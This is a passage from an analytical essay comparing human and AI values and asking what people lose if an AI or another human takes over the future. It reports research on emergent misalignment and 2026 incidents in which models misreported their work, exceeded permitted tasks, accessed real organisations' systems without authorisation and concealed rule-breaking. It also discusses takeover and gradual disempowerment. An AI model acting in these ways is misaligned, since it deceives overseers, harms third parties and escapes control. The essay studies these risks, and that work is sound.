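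This is evidence against easy convergence, but it doesn't show where reflection would end. Philosophers build careers on defending distinctive positions, and a few decades of study is far less reflection than the own-values scale assumes. The survey also can't show whether philosophers began further apart than they are now. And 13% is a large minority if the stakes are high. If a ruler were drawn at random from the philosophers surveyed and imposed their own choice about the machine on everyone, someone who thinks life in the machine is worthless would have about a one-in-eight chance of losing almost everything.

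Even experts' considered judgments can depend on irrelevant details of how a question is presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers moral puzzles in different orders and wordings. These differences affected their answers as much as other academics'. Making the philosophers wait and consider other versions of a case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issue.

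Studies have found that group discussion can move people's views closer together or further apart. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend that brought together more than 500 American voters, whose views on policy moved closer together. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes 63 people in Colorado who discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives. People within each group came to agree more, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

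So the conclusions people reach depend a great deal on whom they reflect with. A weekend's discussion of policy also corrects factual mistakes, and people who learn that a tax would raise less money than they thought may change their votes without changing their values.

One reason to think human values would converge is that much apparent moral disagreement may rest on factual errors, which long reflection would remove. People also share most of their emotional makeup, and many share standards for criticising their own views, such as consistency and fairness. Anyone can also hear the arguments that persuaded someone else.

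However, correcting factual errors doesn't remove disagreements about values or conflicts between selfish desires like Bob's and Sally's. People also reflect along different paths. One person might read a persuasive argument for hedonism at twenty and spend a lifetime building on it, while another might first read it at fifty and find it absurd.

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Let *x* be how far a person's values start from the human average along some dimension. Suppose that reflection turns *x* into

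*kx* + *e*,

where *k* is the fraction of the original difference that survives and *e* is a new difference that comes from the accidents of that person's path. If the variance of *x* is *V* and *e* is independent of it with variance *N*, the variance after reflection is

*k*²*V* + *N*.

If *k* is one half, reflection removes three-quarters of the original variance. But if *N* is 0.75*V*, reflection also adds the same amount back, and people end up as spread out as they began, with equally large new disagreements in place of most of their present ones.

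The model also shows why it matters *what* would make people converge. If good arguments do it, because they can move any intelligent mind, then *k* may be small for an AI as well, and reflection would bring the AI closer to us. If shared human machinery does it, *k* could be small for people and close to 1 for an AI. So someone who expects humans to agree because there is a moral truth for them to find has a reason to worry less about AI too. Only convergence of a specifically human kind makes the AI's future look worse by comparison. (People who never fully agree might still trade with one another, a possibility that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines.)

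I think the evidence suggests that reflection narrows people's differences somewhat, especially where they are wrong about facts. It doesn't suggest that people would reach the near-complete agreement needed to make *H* high if value falls off as fast as Yudkowsky says.

### Where language models' answers fall

Researchers have put similar questions to language models. The models' answers usually resemble those of a fairly narrow group of people.

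*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of short stories about wrongdoing with people's average ratings. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did, but they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The study describes this as a liberal slant, which many humans share. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), people and models did the same tasks. The people's attitudes to risk ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the models clustered in a comparatively narrow part of that range.

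*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models' judgments on the Moral Machine's dilemmas are systematically closer to human preferences. But a comparison of 19 models with the preferences of individual countries, in 107 languages, found weak agreement for most of the models. These results are compatible because a model can approach the world's average preferences without matching those of any one country.

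Models also give nearly the same answer every time when human answers vary. If 60% of people would save the younger of two pedestrians, a model might almost always save the younger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such preferences as exaggerated. But a single person might be just as consistent, since a 60–40 split among people doesn't mean each of them is undecided. The finding shows that a model represents a population poorly, but not that it differs from an individual person.

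*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares proportions more directly. For each moral dilemma, the researchers took the share of people who found an action acceptable, then asked a model the same question as many times as there were human judges. The models matched people where people mostly agreed, and did much worse where people disagreed. The cases that divide people matter most for the present question, because they are the ones in which your values might differ from another person's and in which we would most like to know which side an AI would take.

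Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On the questions that every model answered, the models' average agreement scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries.

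A score of 0.7 on this measure is hard to interpret unless we know how two people would score against each other. Wightman and colleagues divide the gap between two answers by the number of options and subtract the result from 1. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, two people answering independently would differ by 1.6 points on average and score 0.68. A model that always chose the middle option would score 0.76 against the same people without expressing any opinion.

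The scores also leave out questions that some of the models consistently refused to answer, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. More generally, the usual measures compare answers one at a time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that this ignores the correlations among people's answers, which exist because each person has a somewhat consistent outlook. A model could match the average answer to every question and still hold a combination of opinions that no person holds, like the AI with both hedonist and ascetic attitudes.

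### Both distances on one scale

Two studies put people and models on the same scale, and they point in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each question in 625 invented situations. They scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values, as they had with the human answers. They report an average human-to-human distance of 0.527. The 12 closed models in their main table had a mean distance of 0.984 from the human average, and the ten open models had a mean distance of 0.752.

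| | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Centre of the rarest human type | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

At first sight, models are nearly twice as far from people as people are from each other. But the comparison isn't quite like with like, because Zhang and colleagues measure a model's distance from the *average* person. You are usually closer to the average person than to another individual. Let *v* be the average squared distance of a person from the human average, and let *D* be the model's distance from it. The average squared distance is then

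- between two people chosen at random: 2*v*
- between the model and a person chosen at random: *D*² + *v*.

The table's layout allows two readings of 0.527. If it is the typical distance between two people, *v* is about 0.14, and a model at 0.984 is about 2.0 times as far from you as another person is. If it is a typical person's distance from the average, *v* is about 0.28 and the ratio is 1.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio would be about 1.4 on the first reading and 1.1 on the second.

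The formula implies that an AI is closer to you, on average, than another person is whenever *D*² is less than *v*. An AI exactly at the human average would be about 30% closer. By this measure, Grace's claim about AI within the human range would be too weak, because an AI in the middle of that range would be closer to you, on average, than a randomly chosen human would be.

But closeness in this sense isn't the same as value. Although averaging works well for weights, it works badly for designs. If one person wants the galaxies full of one particular design and another wants a different one, a blend might please neither.

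Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models lie outside the range of human values, partly because most of the models are further from the nearest country than any two countries are from each other (the largest distance between two countries is 0.484). But countries are averages over many people. One person interviewed 150,000 times would give a much narrower range of answers than any country, and if that person had unusual values, the answers might be far from every national average. Three of the models in the table are closer to the human average than the centre of the rarest human type is, so they aren't unusually far out, though they may lie in a direction where few people are.

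The measurements also depend heavily on how the researchers ask. An instruction raised one small model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, more than three-quarters of the supposed distance between two people. When models reasoned in writing before answering, the scores of those trained to follow instructions moved towards the human average, but the largest average change in any one value was only 0.056, and this is a very small test of what reflection does to an AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly English prompts and a questionnaire made for humans, which may miss values peculiar to machines. Wightman and colleagues add that the models' training data probably included the survey's questions and published results.

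Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*. They asked 376 people and 75 models how important six qualities were for an ideal AI: performance, adaptability, social good, ethical responsibility, good relations with people, and agency, meaning a strong form of self-direction. They then measured how closely each set of ratings matched the average human pattern. The median person scored 0.317, and 56 of the 75 models did better.

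Lau and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are more human than humans. A model tends to give regular, typical answers, so it lands near the average more easily than an individual with quirks does. People and models both put agency last. The models that did badly mostly had the human order of priorities but exaggerated the gap between agency and everything else.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the closest models to people in Lau's study, at 0.575, but one of the furthest in the table above, so a model's distance from people evidently depends on what the researchers ask about. We can infer little about views on religion, pleasure or the use of galaxies from opinions about what makes a good AI, so I give more weight to Zhang's study as evidence of general values. But neither study measured what people or models would value on reflection, or estimated how much worse a future would be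 for a given distance in values. They support at most the claim that current models' stated values are often about as far from the human average as some humans' values are, and sometimes much further.

### From answers to preferences and conduct

A questionnaire might only show what a model has learned to say. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, instead tests whether a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes fit a single utility function. They report that the fit improves as models become more capable. They also report disturbing preferences, such as models valuing some people's lives more than others'.

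If that is right, the standard picture of an AI as a utility maximiser becomes more realistic as AI improves, and so does the fear of a slightly wrong utility function. But a model forced to choose between two outcomes will express a preference even if it has none that would guide its actions. The studies of preferences and incentives described earlier found a gap between such utilities and behaviour, and doubtful coherence on harder tests. Many humans also value lives unequally and would save a compatriot before a stranger, though they might not say so.

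*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations instead. It used an AI system to extract the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in about 308,000 conversations that called for some judgment, and found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were practical ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

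This is better evidence of everyday behaviour than a survey, but people mostly ask Claude for help with ordinary tasks, so it is not surprising that helpfulness is common. Such conversations don't show what Claude would do if it had great power. Using one AI to classify another's values may also hide errors that both share. The cases where Claude resisted users are perhaps the most informative, since a model that merely mirrored its users would never resist them.

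Researchers have also tested how a small change to a model affects the rest of its behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The training had nothing to do with ethics in general, but the model then gave malicious answers to a selection of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

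So a small, specific error in training doesn't have to stay small or specific. This weakens Grace's suggestion that *d* will be small as long as training is reasonably accurate, because *d* depends on how a model generalises from its errors as well as on how many it learns. The answers also resembled human villainy rather than some alien interest in rulers or tidy code, and villainy could put a future's score well below 0.

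But the result may also support the other side. The control version suggests that the model learned something about the character of an assistant that would harm its users, and that this character came with related attitudes. If bad traits occur together, good ones may too, and training a model to be honest and considerate in many ordinary cases might give it many of the others. That would fit Davidson's view that AI systems learn human concepts of good and bad. However, the traits are only loosely linked. Most answers in the original experiment weren't malicious, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers, so the effect depends on what was already in the model.

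### What frontier models did in 2026

Developers have also reported models breaking rules in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying within limits with pushing through obstacles. Both articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so the size of the problem is unclear from them.

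Anthropic has reported four similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

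These failures may reflect weak concern for others as well as mistaken beliefs, since a model with weak concern may not ask whom it could harm. One of the models seems to have thought its target was part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that the target belonged to an uninvolved third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A person who cared a lot about not harming strangers would have checked more carefully, and Anthropic itself wrote of recklessness.

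Other cases involved less confusion. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke a rule and then hid the evidence. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it represented its actions as concealment. Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) adds milder cases, including models that worked around restrictions on data and one kind of case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says these had minimal real-world impact.

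If Anthropic is right about the motive, the models in these cases look more like Davidson's systems with a drive to complete tasks than like Grace's "monsters". How bad that drive would be for us depends on what else the model values. A model that cares about honesty and permission, but slightly less than it should, has an error in the weights of its values. A model that treats them only as conditions for finishing its work would behave much the same in these tests, but it lacks two components of our values and would drop honesty and permission once nobody could enforce them.

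Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limit it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

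These ratings cover how likely a catastrophe is with present models and safeguards, not how good the future would be if one of these models took over. The risk could be low today even if *A* is close to 0.

The incidents are still relevant to the surveys. The people and the models in Lau's study agreed that an AI should have little agency, yet the next year's models exceeded their authority. And if a model can conceal its actions to look better, its answers about its values deserve less trust. People also flatter themselves in surveys and cut corners at work, but nobody has given a representative group of humans the same tests under the same pressure to finish, so the reports measure only one of the two distances.

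### Why familiar questions settle so little

If you and an AI answered a thousand moral questions, randomly sampled from a larger set, and never disagreed, you could be about 95% confident that you would disagree on less than 0.3% of that set. But this bound applies only to questions of the same kind. Agreement on dilemmas about promises, theft and sick relatives is almost no evidence of agreement on how to design new minds. The bound also wouldn't apply to an AI that searched for the outcomes it rated highest, because the choices it faced wouldn't be a random sample.

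People and AI models can also reach the same ethical judgment for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that three leading models agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of ethical judgments, while the annotators agreed among themselves at a rate of 88.1%. These rates are similar, although agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with each individual. But the paper also compared the reasons for the judgments and found that people and models relied on different moral grounds.

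An AI that agrees with you for different reasons may disagree with you in unfamiliar cases. Imagine that you and an AI both condemn a doctor who lies to a patient. You object because the patient has a right to know, and the AI objects because the patient would be upset to find out. You will agree about nearly every real doctor. Now imagine a civilisation that deceives everyone and can guarantee that nobody ever finds out. You would still object to the deception, but the AI might see nothing wrong with it.

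Even modest changes to a case can expose such differences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a set of scenarios, then varied the context. How well a model agreed with people on the original scenarios only partly predicted whether it would change its answers as people did. Some models that agreed poorly on the originals still changed their answers in the way people did. If agreement on one set of scenarios is an unreliable guide to a model's judgments when the context changes slightly, it is a worse guide to its judgments about futures that no human has experienced.

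All of this also applies to people, whose moral views agree on familiar cases and diverge on unfamiliar ones, as in Alexander's train-line analogy. No one has observed a human deciding what to do with a galaxy. The record of absolute rulers is closer to that case, but those rulers weren't typical people, didn't reflect for centuries, and controlled only parts of one planet.

You know from your own experience how one human mind responds to deceit, boredom and grief, and other people's brains are built on the same plan. So when a friend condemns a lie, you can reasonably guess that they are reacting to it much as you would. That inference is much weaker for a language model, because it learned from descriptions of such reactions. We should therefore be less sure what an AI's values would lead to than what another person's would, even if both have given exactly the same answers so far.

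Greater uncertainty about an AI's values doesn't by itself make the AI worse, since those values could turn out better or worse than expected. But if only a small region of possible values leads to a future you would rate highly, and humans are more likely to be in or near it, then greater uncertainty about the AI's values lowers *A*. If most humans are also outside that region, you lose much less from the added uncertainty.

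Researchers could test this a little more directly by asking people and language models to design a distant civilisation in detail, without assuming scarcity or present human needs. Other people would discuss the designs for several weeks, then score them without knowing who or what had produced each one. This would put both distances, among humans and between humans and AI systems, on something close to the own-values scale. However, the test would still measure what people and models say when their answers have no consequences, and the judges might favour a design because they missed its most serious flaw.

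## When losing your own share of the future matters

Grace allows one exception to her claim that an AI within the human range is no worse than other people. You could still lose a great deal to such an AI if resources would be put to vastly better use under your values than under another human's, you expected to get some small part of the future, and you will now get much less. Grace thinks it isn't obvious that these conditions hold. If they do, she says, you should worry about "more general problems than AI", presumably because you would lose just as much to anyone else who took your share.

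### What a share is worth

Let *s* be the share of the future you expect, and let *v* be the worth to you, per unit of resources, of what other people do with the rest. Your own use of a unit counts as 1. If your values are resource-linear, the future scores

*s* + (1 − *s*)*v*.

Now suppose that an AI takes everything, and that its use of resources is exactly as good as other people's by your values. The future then scores *v*, and you have lost

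*s*(1 − *v*).

If you expected a share of 1%, the results are:

| Worth of others' use (*v*) | Score with your share | Score without it | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.01099 | 0.001 | 91% |

If *v* is about equal to *s*, losing your small share halves the value of the future, because that share would have produced as much value as everything else combined. How low *v* is depends on how quickly a future loses value as the values shaping it diverge from yours.

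The bottom row is less alarming than the last column suggests. On the own-values scale, you lose 0.005 in the top row and just under 0.01 in the bottom one, and you can never lose more than *s*. But the loss in the bottom row is much harder to make up for. Others would have to use their resources eleven times as well, compared with only 1% better in the top row. So if you think *v* is about a half, you will probably do more good by improving other people's decisions than by protecting your own share.

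If the future were divided equally among eight billion people, losing your share would halve the future's value to you only if you considered other people's use of a galaxy about a ten-billionth as good as your own. If you considered it a thousandth as good (*v* = 0.001), you would lose about one part in eight million of that value.

Your share of the future includes what goes to other people who hold your values. If one person in a thousand would use resources as you would, an equal division would give your values a 0.1% share. Barnett and Shah disagreed about how to preserve such a share. Barnett suggested that anyone who fears value drift should try to keep the present generation alive, since its preferences would survive with it. Shah thought it would be far better to spread your values, because many future people may agree with you more than many people alive now do.

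Suppose your values are resource-linear and everyone gets an equal share of resources to use alone. The future's score is then the average of the scores you would give to rule by each person, which is also the score you should expect from a ruler chosen at random. In the earlier example, a joint decision scored 0.5 and a typical human's rule scored 0.2. The extra 0.3 can't come merely from everyone having a share, so it has to come from something people do together, such as trading or changing one another's minds.

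An AI might also use resources worse than people would. If its use is worth *a* per unit, you lose

*s*(1 − *v*) + (*v* − *a*).

If your share is 1%, *v* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1, you lose 0.005 from losing your share and 0.4 from the AI replacing other people. You would suffer the second loss, which is nearly all of the total, even if you had never expected a share. If *v* is 0.001 and *a* is 0, the loss from your share is about ten times the other. An AI that was slightly better than other people could make up for taking your share. If *v* is 0.2, the AI's use of the future would have to be worth 0.208 to do so.

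Shah's toy model of a million possible sets of values is an extreme case of this formula. His own values get a weight of 1/1,000 if humans decide and an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 if a misaligned AI does. He loses 99.9% of the value in this model because every other set of values is worthless to him. If each of the others were worth 0.1, he would expect about 0.1009 from humans and just over 0.1 from the AI, a loss of less than 1%.

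The model also draws human values and AI values from the same pool, so humans have an advantage only because they are known to include Shah. Suppose instead that other humans' values were worth 0.1 to him and the AI's were worth 0.01. A future shaped by humans would then be about ten times better for him, but hardly any of that advantage would come from the weight on his own values.

A divided future also weakens the argument that the stakes are all or nothing. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought considers a version based on the claim that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, and finds that version inadequate. One possible reason is that, even if everyone else's use of resources is worth nothing to you, the future still scores 0.1 under the formula when people who share your values hold a tenth of the resources.

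### Values that a little can satisfy

Losing your own share of the future matters much more if your values are satiable. Dividing the 20 billion galaxies within our reach equally among eight billion people would give each person two and a half. If you want a long and happy life among people you love, one galaxy would be far more than enough. Your equal share would then give you a score near 1, and losing it could reduce your score to near 0. If your values were resource-linear, the same share would give you a score of about a ten-billionth.

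However, an AI could satisfy you just as cheaply as other people could. It would have to set aside only one galaxy in 20 billion, so you could score its future near 1 even if it wasted all the others. You should care less about who controls the future, and more about whether they would leave you a little of it. (This assumes that you don't mind what happens elsewhere. Someone who is horrified by torture in distant galaxies won't be content just because their own galaxy is pleasant.)

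Most people probably have wishes of both kinds. Suppose satiable wishes account for 30% of your score and resource-linear ones for 70%, your share is 1%, and *v* is 0.1. Losing everything would lower your score by about 0.306. If an AI left you one galaxy, your score would fall by only about 0.006.

Other people's wishes matter too, because they affect *v*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the argument that very rich people will soon run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. It accepts that most resources will probably go to wishes that are hard to satisfy fully, but these could also be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Billionaires now own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching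 their capital, but they give away about $50 billion. So wealth alone may not make other people's use of the galaxies much better by your values.

It also matters whether *s* is a portion you are sure to get or a chance of controlling everything. If your values are linear in resources, 1% of the galaxies and a 1% chance of controlling all of them give you the same expected score. If one galaxy would satisfy you, the sure portion is worth nearly 1, while the chance of control is worth only about 0.01, assuming any other winner would leave you nothing.

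People with satiable values therefore have a strong reason to settle. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues more generally that agents with different values who compete for power may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. This can also be true of agents with resource-linear values, because fighting uses up resources. If two groups each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what they are fighting over, both should prefer to split it equally without a war. A group that was 95% sure of winning would refuse half. But even if it saw no value in what the other group would do with the rest, it should accept any peaceful share above 86%.

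### Ways to lose a share

An AI takeover would reduce your share to whatever the AI chose to leave you, and so would a human takeover, unless the new ruler happened to agree with you. If you rate the two rulers' uses of resources equally, you lose *s*(1 − *v*) in both cases. Any difference between the losses depends on what the rulers want, as in Davidson's comparison.

Power can also become concentrated without a single ruler. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, they are less likely to include anyone with the right moral view. Suppose one person in a thousand shares your values. If ten people chosen at random decide the future, there is a 99% chance that none of them shares your values. If ten thousand people decide, at least one almost certainly does. Your values' expected share of the future is 0.1% either way, but with only ten people deciding, there is probably nobody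 to bargain on your behalf.

You can also keep everything you own and still lose most of your share of the future. Hanson discusses this in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers's warning that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster by our standards. One fear he considers is that richer agents will outbid us. When cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower relative wages, and the horses did far worse. Your access to many goods doesn't depend on how rich you are compared with others, but your access to some does, such as houses with a sea view.

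Suppose you own 1% of everything and your wealth grows by 5% a year, while everyone else's grows by 10%. After a century you will be about 130 times richer, but you will own only about 0.01% of the total. Hanson observes that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights are secure. Your savings would do so in this example, but your descendants would control a much smaller share of the total than you do now. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save more than others, so they could eventually own a larger share, provided nobody settles the most important questions first.

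*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss that requires neither a takeover nor an AI that disobeys its users. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps more importantly because these systems need human work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did the work, people would earn and spend less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Harmful ideologies now tend to fail if they ruin the communities that hold them, but they might survive if machines could spread them without human help.

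People might see all this coming and still fail to prevent it. Companies that kept humans in charge could lose business to those that didn't, and the companies that gained most from automation could use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich or get richer while machines increasingly make the decisions and direct the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Someone with satiable values might hardly notice the milder degree but would lose everything in the severe one, while someone with resource-linear values would already have lost nearly their whole share in the milder one.

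David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares people in such an economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he points out that the aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no decisive explanation of how humans would eventually lose even a small income. His biggest reason for hope is that AI advisers that really served their users might help people notice the danger. But governments may not let citizens have advisers that help them organise against the government.

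A slow loss of your share of the future could also lead to a sudden one, through a coup. Someone who attempts a coup today has to persuade a lot of soldiers to go along with it. Duvenaud expects coups to become much easier if robots replace the soldiers and a few people control the robots.

If you lose your share gradually, it may not go to anyone with human-like values. Duvenaud thinks competition will preserve sight, memory and communication, because they are useful to almost any creature. It will not preserve children's laughter, family farms or particular languages unless someone protects them. So as your own share shrinks, what the rest of the world does with its resources may also become worth less to you.

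The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how much it matters that humans disagree about the future. Duvenaud answered that disagreement limits how good any compromise can be, but we should at least try to give some human compromise what it wants rather than let competition decide. The formula supports this advice if you expect *v* to be higher than *a*, whatever your own share. Wiblin later suggested that you could worry instead about your values losing out to other humans' values. Duvenaud objected that the paper is about institutions that come to serve people less well as AI takes over more of their work. Grace's exception therefore covers only part of what Duvenaud fears.

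### Protection from law and property

Hanson thinks Chalmers worries too much about whether AI systems share our values. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so they feared strangers. Since then, humans have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which let very different people live together. The parties need to know what behaviour to expect from each other and how to translate what the others say, but they don't need the same goals. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and AI systems live intermingled and settle their disputes through the same institutions. Hanson later added that he wasn't saying we have nothing to fear from robots, or that their values make no difference. He thinks worrying about values distracts people from better ways to keep the peace.

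Shared institutions would give AI systems a selfish reason to respect your property. If the court that protects your house also protects an AI's data centre, the AI has a reason to want honest courts. But an honest court can still enforce laws that work against you.

Duvenaud gives a modern example. Some people favour property taxes because they push older owners out of houses larger than they need and make room for families. In a machine economy where land had become scarce, ten people on an acre might seem "criminally decadent" if the same acre could support millions of virtual minds. The owners could then lose their land through an ordinary tax, without any theft.

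Property law also protects mainly what people already own, and nobody owns the other galaxies. If every AI respected property rights forever, you would keep your house and savings, which might be all you need if your values are satiable. But the other galaxies would still go to whoever could reach them first or pay the most, and that probably wouldn't be you. Hanson's proposal therefore offers much more to people with satiable values than to people with resource-linear ones.

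A commenter told Carlsmith that population growth shrinks everyone's relative power without making them worse off. The commenter applied this argument to a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems, but set a similar limit by excluding AI systems that are warlike, stay outside our culture or form a natural coalition against humans.

How much you can do depends on both your share and the size of the total. If your share falls to a tenth of what it was while the economy grows to twenty times its size, you have twice as much as before. Newcomers who work and invent can therefore make you better off even as your share falls. But the number of galaxies within reach doesn't increase when more agents arrive, so a tenth of your old share leaves you with a tenth as many galaxies.

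### Getting more out of a share

So far, everyone has used their resources separately, but people with different values can often do better by pooling them. For example, Grace's lover of red things and her lover of cubes can share red cubes as long as energy is plentiful. But suppose energy is the limit, and painting an object takes one unit while reshaping it takes another. A red cube then takes two units, so sharing red cubes gives each person no more of what they love than using half the energy alone would.

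Forethought calls something that serves two sets of values at once a "hybrid good". If one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, they could fill the galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half the resources and sees no value in the other's favourite use of them. If they act separately, each gets 50% of the value it would get from using all the resources for its own ideal. If each considers the hybrid 80% as good as its ideal, both get 80% by devoting all the resources to the hybrid.

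People can also divide resources according to what each wants most. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a world where most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, both get nearly the best future they could have. Groups could make similar trades if they prefer different kinds of stars, disagree about how much to care about the near future, or differ in how much risk they will accept.

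In Greenblatt's example of a minority doing especially well, 10% of people, counted by wealth, reflect on their morals and want to use vast amounts of computation to do good, while the other 90% mostly compete for status. The status-seekers might bid up the prices of the finest land on Earth or the most impressive stars, and the minority could then buy computation cheaply. If the prized places make up 1% of all resources, the minority might get most of the rest, raising its effective share from 10% to well over half. Greenblatt accepts that the minority would lose this advantage if huge computers became the status symbol instead. He thinks that is unlikely unless people reflect a lot, in which case he expects more of them to be altruistic anyway.

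The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a compromise between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who think a great future must be radically different. That could work if the first group only wants human societies to exist somewhere, but it would be much harder if they also considered galaxies without them a terrible waste.

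Trade does little for two groups that both have resource-linear values and want quite specific things. Agreeing about most things can even make trade harder. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have similar values, but no act of worship can serve both gods, so each could gain more by trading with Claudia. Hanson similarly argues that people who love sea views are better off if their rich neighbours prefer mountains.

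Carlsmith's two groups of utilitarians, who have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, would have the same difficulty, and you and a slightly misaligned AI might too. An AI that cared only about some rare kind of star might leave you everything else, but an AI whose idea of happiness differed slightly from yours would want the same galaxies as you for nearly the same purpose.

Trade could still remove many of your competitors. People with satiable values would sell most of their galaxies cheaply, and the others would divide those galaxies up. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with approximately resource-linear values as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is such an altruist, the altruists might therefore control about 1% of the resources that matter to them. Such deals might be cheaper to make early, because people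 who aren't yet rich may settle for enough to satisfy their ordinary wishes. Once they have that, their remaining wants may be resource-linear and much harder to satisfy.

These considerations have changed MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He used to put it at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments, and later settled on 5–10%. He was estimating moral value, so the figure for your own values could be quite different.

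Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or not. If people carried out enough threats to use up 1% of all resources, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the future's score would fall by 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, even though threats could cancel most of the gains from trade.

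### Trade with an AI that has all the power

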